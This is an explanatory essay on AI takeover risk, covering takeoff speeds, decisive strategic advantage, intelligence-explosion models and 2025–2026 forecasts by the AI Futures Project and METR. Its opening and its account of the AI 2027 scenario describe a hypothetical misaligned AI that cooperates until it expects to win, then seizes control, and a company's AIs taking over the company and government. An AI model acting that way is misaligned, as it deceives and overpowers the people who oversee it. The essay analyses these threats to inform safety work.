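# AI that knows its own abilities: how it might plan around them, and how fast it could gain dominance

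## The worry and its separate claims

AI safety is the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. One of its oldest arguments is about speed. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence "far behind". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes the passage as one of the canonical statements of the idea. Researchers still disagree about how long the process would take and how soon afterwards such machines could control the world.

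A more specific version of this worry involves an AI that knows its own abilities. Suppose an AI controls a robot that it knows is faster and stronger than any person. Suppose also that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or the public intend. It might cooperate until it expected to win a confrontation, and then act. If a superhuman system could then take control of the world within days or weeks, nobody would have time to correct anything, and most of the safety research done on weaker systems might turn out to be irrelevant.

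This worry contains at least five claims:

1. Self-knowledge: the AI can predict, before trying, whether it will succeed at a task.
2. Motive: the AI has goals that make it attractive to use its abilities against people.
3. Timing: the AI can choose its moment, and chooses one at which it expects to win.
4. Speed: the AI's advantage grows into control of the world before people can respond.
5. Futility: because of that speed, other safety research makes no difference.

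The robot example makes the first three claims vivid but does little to illustrate the fourth. One machine, even a very strong one, can overpower only the people in a room. Dominating the world takes many more machines, or control over the people and institutions that already have them.

### How the claims depend on each other

Self-knowledge and motive are independent. An AI could predict its own performance perfectly and have no goal that conflicts with anyone's. Its self-knowledge would then make it safer, because it would decline tasks it was going to fail. A misaligned AI could also misjudge its abilities badly, and then it would probably act too early and fail visibly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that all the models they tested overrated themselves. They conclude that this poor self-knowledge limits the present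 risk from several kinds of misalignment, but add that self-knowledge could improve quickly.

The timing claim assumes that the AI has a motive and knows its own abilities. Without that knowledge, it can only guess when its chances are good. It also needs some idea of how those chances will change, so the timing claim depends on the speed claim as well. Expecting to be far stronger next year, for example, would give an AI a reason to wait.

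The speed claim doesn't depend on the AI making forecasts about itself. Luuk lists six linked conditions for what the paper calls catastrophic supremacy, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks: (1) a superintelligent AI exists; (2) it either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it; (3) if it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it fast; (4) it turns knowledge into control fast; (5) the knowledge and control suffice for catastrophe; and (6) it misuses them at once. Luuk argues that a chain of this kind would be enough for catastrophic supremacy, and none of the conditions involves the AI's predictions of its own success. A superintelligent AI would presumably predict well anyway, so fast dominance and accurate self-prediction may occur together in practice. But an AI that gained an overwhelming position without foreseeing it would be just as dangerous.

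The futility claim rests on the most assumptions. It holds only if the motive and speed claims are both true and safety research cannot affect an AI's goals before the fast phase begins. Anyone who thinks earlier research could remove the motive can accept the speed claim in full and still reject futility.

The whole worry requires all five claims to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave every claim an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). This figure is only an illustration, and it is less reassuring than it seems because a catastrophe doesn't require all five claims to be true. If a misaligned AI took ten years to gain control of the world, the outcome would still be catastrophic even though the speed claim was false.

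There is some evidence that public disagreement about AI divides along these lines. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. For existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival, they compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 per cent of root disagreements but only 28.6 per cent of premises, and forecasts made up 25.7 per cent of root disagreements but only 10.7 per cent of premises. Claims about present facts made up a much smaller share of root disagreements (19.0 per cent) than of premises (38.6 per cent). The same was true of claims about values, though the gap was smaller.

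The worked example compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what the technology can do today. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a population of well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the historical record of countermeasures applies when there is no second chance. Four further disagreements derive from the question of gradualness, so much of the dispute seems to depend on speed. The sample consists of guests on one podcast, so it shows how prominent people argue in public, not who is right.

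### What it means for an AI to know something about itself

To say that an AI knows its own abilities means only that its predictions of success and failure match what happens when it tries. An AI could meet this definition whether or not it is conscious. Barkan and colleagues test for this kind of self-knowledge by asking a language model how likely it is to solve a programming task, having it attempt the task separately, and comparing the two. The procedure doesn't test for consciousness. A weather program that attaches a margin of error to its forecast has a limited version of the same ability, and nobody takes the margin as a sign of inner experience. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also treats a model's prediction of its own performance as a practical skill that helps it solve problems efficiently, and treats the question of whether models can introspect on their internal states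 as a parallel line of research.

Situational awareness is an AI's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. It differs from self-knowledge of capability, which an AI shows when it correctly predicts that its robot will drop a 90-kilogram crate. An AI shows situational awareness when it recognises that it is a language model, that it is steering a robot in a warehouse, and that today's job is a test.

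An AI can know its own abilities without understanding its situation, and vice versa. A system might judge perfectly which crates it can lift without knowing that engineers are watching, or understand its circumstances perfectly but be wrong about what it can lift. The timing claim requires some of both kinds of knowledge, because the chance of success depends on the AI's strength and on who is in a position to stop it.

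### Takeoff speeds

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or longer. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, explains that the duration matters because it determines which responses are feasible. For example, a legislature has more options in a takeoff that lasts ten years than in one that lasts an afternoon.

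Bostrom's model of the process is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Takeoff is fast if optimization power rises steeply, for instance because AI has begun to do the research itself, while recalcitrance rises little or not at all. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. The reading-group notes lay out the argument in ten steps, but their writer was not persuaded. The most controversial step, according to the notes, is the assumption that, around human level, either the effort already being applied is enough to set off explosive growth or the AI is close to driving most of its own improvement.

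Other writers use the same words for different durations, so they often talk past one another. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* applies "slow" to gains over months or years, which Bostrom calls moderate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of rapid takeoff, wrote in 2008 of "weeks or less", a span that falls partly between Bostrom's fast and moderate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be extremely rapid growth by any historical standard.

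Duration also leaves out two properties of a takeoff that matter for control of the world. The textbook chapter separates speed from continuity (whether progress follows a predictable curve or jumps) and from polarity (whether one system pulls far ahead or several advance together). If five rival laboratories went through a takeoff side by side in a few weeks, it might leave none of them in charge.

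### Three clocks

Bostrom calls the kind of lead at stake a decisive strategic advantage. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Dominance means using that advantage. How large the advantage must be depends on everyone else's position. According to the encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the holder may have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

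An actor can have such an advantage without using it. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later instalment of the same reading group, one participant suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage while it was the only country with atomic bombs, but did not use that advantage. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard. If people cannot agree, even in hindsight, on whether the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945, they are unlikely to recognise a decisive lead in AI when it appears.

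"How soon?" can therefore refer to three different periods. The table lists them alongside the dates in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo.

| Clock | Runs from | Runs to | Dates in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | today | human-level AI | during 2027 |
| Takeoff | human-level AI | superintelligence | complete by December 2027 |
| Dominance | superintelligence | control of the world | 2030 |

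Forecasts for the arrival clock vary widely. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, report a median of 2047 from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. They also report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, and estimates of one to four years from some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies. None of these dates determines how long the other two clocks run. For example, human-level AI could arrive next year and then take a decade to improve much further.

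*AI 2027* illustrates how a short takeoff could be followed by a much longer wait for dominance. In the scenario, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year after coding is automated. In the darker of the two endings, misaligned AI spends 2028 and 2029 directing the construction of robots and factories, which build more of both, and takes over completely only in 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, discusses this timing in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says the AI waits two years because it has little to lose by waiting and wants to be extremely confident that it can survive without human labour. He does not defend the exact figure, and says he and his co-authors did not think much about the precise timing.

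Those two years don't help people in the scenario, because Lifland puts the point of no return, after which nobody could have stopped the takeover, at the end of 2027, when daily life still looked mostly normal. A long time to dominance is reassuring only if people can still intervene during it. *AI 2027* is a story, and its authors consider many of its details individually unlikely, but it shows that the combination is coherent, which is enough to support the distinction.

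A long gap could also open simply because capability advances quickly inside laboratories while the wider economy hardly changes. In this case, which Sarma and colleagues describe, outsiders see little of the progress until somebody decides to deploy the systems. Conversely, AI might take decades to pass human level, come to run factories, power grids and armies along the way, and then need only days to take over.

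People disagree about how closely the speed of takeoff is tied to the speed of gaining dominance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* observes that Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage rests mainly on a very rapid takeoff, because no existing institution could check a change that takes days or hours. Doubts about such a takeoff therefore also weaken the case for dominance. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, and said that without them he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo later argued that a decisive advantage does not require such fast changes.

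As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. No publicly available model is a superintelligence, and AI still depends on people to build and maintain the machines it runs on.

From this starting point, there are three broad views on how fast dominance could come. The first is that AI that automates AI research could produce superintelligence within months, and dominance soon after. The second, from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), is that a modest lead could become decisive even while progress stays gradual, although Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw in one of the original arguments. The third, which Luuk defends, is that physical experiments, and the institutions that decide what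 an AI may do, set the pace however intelligent the AI becomes.

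## The view that superintelligence could arrive within months

Some researchers expect takeoff to last months rather than decades, mainly because of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. This argument is based on Good's idea of machines that design still better machines.

Good called the machine that would start the process "ultraintelligent". As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky later separated getting better at a task from getting better at improving. A chess program that practises gets better only at chess, whereas an AI that finds a better way to train AI has improved the process that will produce its successor, so every later improvement benefits. Yudkowsky expected such a process to take "weeks or less". Davidson and Houlden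 (2025), whose own forecasts are more conservative, report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that Bostrom also found days or weeks plausible.

The current version of the argument starts from AI research rather than intellect in general, and it doesn't require new factories. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. This is conceivable because the improvements are in software. A company with an AI that can do a researcher's job can run as many copies as its chips allow, and better algorithms work on the chips it already owns. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes AIs that get "more capable, which makes them faster at doing research", which in turn makes them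 more capable.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo is unpersuaded by the common objection that today's AI lacks something essential. He describes the past ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He takes two limitations seriously: AI doesn't keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than they do. But he suspects that AI could automate most AI research without overcoming either, and that the automated researchers would soon overcome both.

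### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a model that turns this argument into a simulation with three stages. In the first, AI improves at coding until it could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, which the project calls an automated coder. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves AI without human help. In the model, AI counts as superintelligent once its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

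In some runs of the simulation, the last stage takes months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has added much more computing power.

### The feedback loop as an equation

The outcome depends on two tendencies that work against each other. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but improving AI gets better at finding them. To compare the two, the model needs three quantities. Research effort is the amount of useful research that a laboratory does in a given time. Research stock is all the effort so far, added up. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. The loop works like this:

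1. Research effort adds to the research stock.
2. A larger stock makes software more efficient. Gaining one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of efficiency takes β orders of magnitude of stock, so a high β means that ideas are hard to find.
3. More efficient software makes AI a better researcher. One order of magnitude of efficiency returns m orders of magnitude of effort.
4. The extra effort adds to the stock faster, and the cycle repeats.

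Call the research stock S. By step 2, efficiency equals S^(1/β). By step 3, effort equals efficiency to the power m, which is S^(m/β). Effort is also the rate at which the stock grows, so in suitable units:

dS/dt = S^(m/β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, S^(m/β − 1). If m equals β, the exponent is zero, so the rate is constant and the stock grows exponentially. If m exceeds β, the rate rises with the stock, so growth is faster than exponential. If m is below β, the rate falls as the stock grows.

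To see how much this matters, let the stock S start at 1, and choose the unit of time so that S would double by t = 1 if effort stayed at its starting level.

| m/β | Formula for S | S at t = 1 | S at t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 |

At t = 1, the stock in the fastest case is less than twice the stock in the slowest, but by t = 1.9 it is about a hundred times as large. Anyone watching early on would have trouble telling which case they were in.

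At t = 2, the formula for the fastest case divides by zero and the stock becomes infinite. This impossible result arises because the formula holds m and β constant forever and lets every improvement take effect instantly. In reality, software can only become so efficient on a given chip, and training a new AI takes time. Davidson and Houlden include the efficiency limit in their own model, so returns to research worsen and progress slows as software approaches it.

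Even without the infinity, each doubling would come sooner than the last for a time. Researchers disagree about how long this would continue. Davidson and Houlden expect progress to keep accelerating through at least several orders of magnitude of software improvement. Erdil and Barnett, whose work they cite, doubt that the acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude.

The equation also doesn't fix the length of a unit of time. If the starting effort would double the stock in six months, t = 2 comes after one year, but if doubling would take five years, it comes after ten. So m > β leads to a takeoff within months only if the research is already moving quickly when the loop closes. A loop with m slightly below β could still produce very large gains in a short time if it started fast enough.

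### Why research taste matters more than coding speed

A laboratory might have enough chips to run 100 large experiments a month. Faster coding helps as long as chips sit idle waiting for code. Once AI writes code as quickly as the chips can use it, coding ten times faster adds nothing, because the laboratory still runs 100 experiments. Better taste in choosing experiments continues to help. If 2 experiments in 100 used to produce something useful and better choices raise that to 10, the laboratory gets five times as many useful results from the same chips.

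This is why the AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive any explosion with a fixed supply of computing power. It calls the case in which m exceeds β a "taste-only singularity". In that case, once AI does all the research, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

One objection to the whole idea is that most attempts to make language models improve themselves stall quickly, as Zhang and colleagues found in a review. One well-known method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, plateaus after a few rounds, and models that get no outside feedback often make their answers worse. This is stronger evidence against an AI that improves by reflection alone than against one that works as human researchers do, because the second kind can run training experiments to find out whether its ideas work. But the results do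 suggest that an intelligence explosion would need such experiments, and the resources they require are central to the case for a slower path to dominance.

### How large are m and β?

The project derives β from how much software efficiency has improved for a given amount of research. It calculates m from two other estimates: how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher does, and how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable overall. Lifland's central estimate for the first was 3.7 times. To estimate the second, the project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is indirect evidence, since taste might improve more slowly than skills that are easier to test.

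The median values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. A tenfold gain in software efficiency therefore requires about 2.1 times the research stock (10^0.315) but multiplies effort by only about 1.8 (10^0.248), so the loop slows down. If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 20 per cent longer in the median case.

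The older model behind *AI 2027* gave a ratio of about 0.7 instead. At that ratio, any number of doublings would take, in total, no more than a little over three times as long as the first. The two models differ mainly because taste improves more slowly in the newer one.

The median is not very far from the dividing line, since a 27 per cent increase in m would take it above β. The uncertainty is also wide. In 38 per cent of the simulations successive doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in the older model. Runs without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because computing power keeps growing and coding automation contributes a little.

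Even members of the project disagree about m. They have said that the biggest source of disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland about takeoff is how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August 2026, after seeing an unpublished evaluation of research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of this speed from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the gap between researchers from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed was already 3. The project warns that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

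### The December 2025 forecasts

With Lifland's values, the model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 gave a date around the end of 2031 for full coding automation, several years later than the 2027 or 2028 that the *AI 2027* model had given for a similar milestone. Part of the delay came from correcting the older model's mistake of treating gains in software efficiency as though they never got harder to achieve, which left out the diminishing returns that β represents. The older model had also ignored the computing power that experiments use.

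Lifland's simulations gave a 26 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43 per cent chance of doing so in less than three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards a faster takeoff, and said he trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on arrival dates. Lifland, a lead forecaster in a group that has done as much as anyone to make the case for a fast takeoff, therefore thought a takeoff of under a year was a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

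In the model, takeoff tends to be faster when a superhuman coder arrives sooner. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have doublings that speed up more sharply than in the older model, about twice the share among all simulations. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that if full coding automation comes soon, it must have taken relatively little computing power and research, which suggests that getting from there to superintelligence will also take relatively little. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the connection holds. He argues that if automation comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have piled up by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

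### METR's simpler model

The arrival dates depended heavily on the "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that the horizon was doubling at a fairly steady pace. The AI Futures Project extended this trend to estimate when AI could replace a coding staff.

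Lifland thinks successive doublings of an AI's horizon should get easier. In the AXRP interview he argues that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, so its horizon must at some point become infinite, which cannot happen if it keeps doubling at a steady rate. He also thinks going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, whereas an AI that can plan and correct itself through a 100-year task already has most of what it needs for a 500-year one. He admits the exact shape of the curve is very hard to set, and that he relied partly on intuition.

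The researcher Thomas Kwa objects to this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that nobody can define the time horizon precisely enough to settle that parameter. If he is right, the model's dates partly reflect an assumption that no available data can check.

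Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does these tasks quickly, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. But research also needs computing power. If that stays the same, a hundred times the labour produces only about 1.6 to 5 times as much research, over the range of values that Kwa considers for the returns to labour.

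Kwa made the model cautious by assuming that AI never automates every task and gains nothing extra from superhuman research taste. The median simulation still passes 99 per cent automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, helped by rapid growth in computing power. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The work took about 15 hours and its inputs are mostly educated guesses, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

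The two models therefore disagree less than the gap between 2028 and 2049 suggests. METR's objection is a good reason to distrust precise dates for full coding automation, but Kwa still expects AI to transform AI research within about a decade. His model also doesn't cover the step from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence, so it provides no evidence about whether m exceeds β, which a takeoff within months mostly depends on.

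### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts moved earlier three times in the following year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had estimated that time horizons double every 5.5 months. After new AI systems continued the faster trend seen since 2024, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

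Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded much of Kwa's point in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreement about the shape of the trend leads to vastly different predictions. They added two other starting points, AI company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI).

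In the simplest version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 times, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20 times. The excess would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so uplift would reach the automated coder's level in spring 2028. The starting figures are uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the AI Futures Project thinks employees probably overestimate it.

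All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely. The earlier model assumed that AI would benefit from a better algorithm immediately, but a company must first train a new AI with it. Halstead worried that there might be other such delays and gave a 25 per cent chance that something would make takeoff last at least six months.

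The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

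Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which would mean that events are running five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

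| Forecast made in | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters during 2027 |

Other people drew similar conclusions. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The round-up also includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, and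 a section on the many sceptics.

The evidence from Anthropic is the best so far that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Lorica adds that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. The result contradicts a model that had assigned it a probability below 4 per cent, but the measurement is so uncertain that either could be wrong.

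Acceleration today also need not lead to an explosion later. Handing research tasks from people to AI speeds up progress whatever the values of m and β. The condition m > β concerns what happens once AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden make the same separation, treating the initial speed-up from automation as one parameter and whether progress then accelerates as another. A doubled pace at Anthropic makes the initial speed-up much more credible. It isn't a measurement of m, but it does bear less directly on whether progress would keep accelerating, because it suggests that a given amount of progress in AI produces more research than the forecasters had assumed.

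None of these dates accounts for a decision to slow down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a slowdown scenario, according to a reader's comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The comment says that AI pauses at the level of top human experts, and that advances such as cures for diseases begin to appear in the late 2030s. Despite its title, the scenario is therefore compatible with a forecast of 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a similar slowdown in reality, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a misaligned one should not design its successors.

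## The view that a modest lead could bring dominance without a sudden jump

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one company or country could end up in control of the world even if AI improves gradually. He was replying to a common objection to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The objection is that many projects will advance side by side, buying and stealing one another's ideas, and that if one edges ahead, the others will unite against it. People who raise it often cite Christiano, who said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo assumed that Christiano was right and still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

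### Turning months into years

The argument depends on a simple conversion:

equivalent lead = lead in calendar time × speed-up

If technology advances 20 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, a six-month lead is equivalent to a ten-year lead then. Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year lead at an ordinary pace of progress would probably be enough for world domination, so the faster progress gets, the shorter the lead a project needs.

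| Speed-up | What a six-month lead is worth | Calendar lead worth 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 3 years |
| 20 times | 10 years | 18 months |
| 60 times | 30 years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | under 4 months |

The 2019 essay equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the ordinary rate, but the speeds it assumes give only a third of that, or 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead meets the 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as usual.

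Kokotajlo takes this standard from military history. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer side's only risk would be running out of ammunition. He also uses chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

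One reader objected that Germany's tanks would soon have stopped, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe before the fuel ran out, but admitted he might be wrong. A company whose AI had designed weapons decades ahead of their time would face the same supply problem, since it would have to build them with today's factories and materials.

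Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from countries that were already large, whereas an AI company is a tiny part of the world economy. Kokotajlo's counterexample was Hernán Cortés, who arrived in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and population and ruled it three years later. But Cortés relied heavily on local allies, so his case fits a takeover from within better than an outright conquest.

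### The flaw in the argument

Although a 30-year lead would be powerful, no country built one up during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo argued that a single company can keep secrets better than an entire economy can, and that leaks depend on people, who would not leak 10 to 100 times as fast even if innovation sped up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. A leading AI project could therefore use everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own secret, and pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

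*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, by the same author, explains that the original argument confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the nearest rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 50 that the rival lacks, which puts the leader six months ahead. If progress then speeds up 20-fold, the rival gains 2,000 ideas a year, and the same 50 ideas would put the leader only about nine days ahead.

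| Leader's hoard after the speed-up | Calendar lead | Value at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ideas (unchanged) | 9 days | 6 months |
| 100 ideas (doubled) | 18 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 ideas (20 times as many) | 6 months | 10 years |

A six-month lead today becomes a ten-year lead only if the leader's hoard of secret ideas grows as fast as everything else. That could happen if every project kept all its ideas secret. The projects would then pass through the same stages at different times, like two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If the leader instead makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

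Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. Sharing progress more widely makes it harder for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He still accepted the conversion, and that leads of about four months to three years are reasonably common in technology. His revised argument therefore requires a project to start with such a lead and keep it, in calendar time, through several years of rapid progress. He thought this was plausible if research was concentrated, so that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in the past, because spying and leaking will speed up less than technology.

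### The cost of secrecy

Critics of the 2019 essay had argued that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, whereas a company that keeps its technology to itself depends on its investors' money. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, had run at a loss for years. But he conceded it was somewhat plausible that, in an economy growing many times faster than today's, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be poor by comparison a few years later.

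A company can reduce the cost by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine and the leading AI companies now do with their best models. A government could also tax the whole booming economy to fund its own secret project.

Christiano replied that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already have to account for a large part of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

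So the two men disagree much more about companies than about countries, partly because they have different events in mind. In the 2021 review, Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the United States government from within, through lobbying and activism made more effective by technology, rather than fighting the country. Usually the company's own AIs have taken over the company first. The objection about total spending is weaker against that kind of takeover, because the company would be using the government's resources.

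### Could a lead feed itself?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which the first actor to automate AI research can never be caught, because the research feedback loop keeps widening even a small gap. But as in the example of the two cars, a rival that enters the same feedback loop six months later may fall further behind in capability while staying six months behind in time. To keep the rival from ever catching up, the leader must use its advantage within those six months or slow the rival down.

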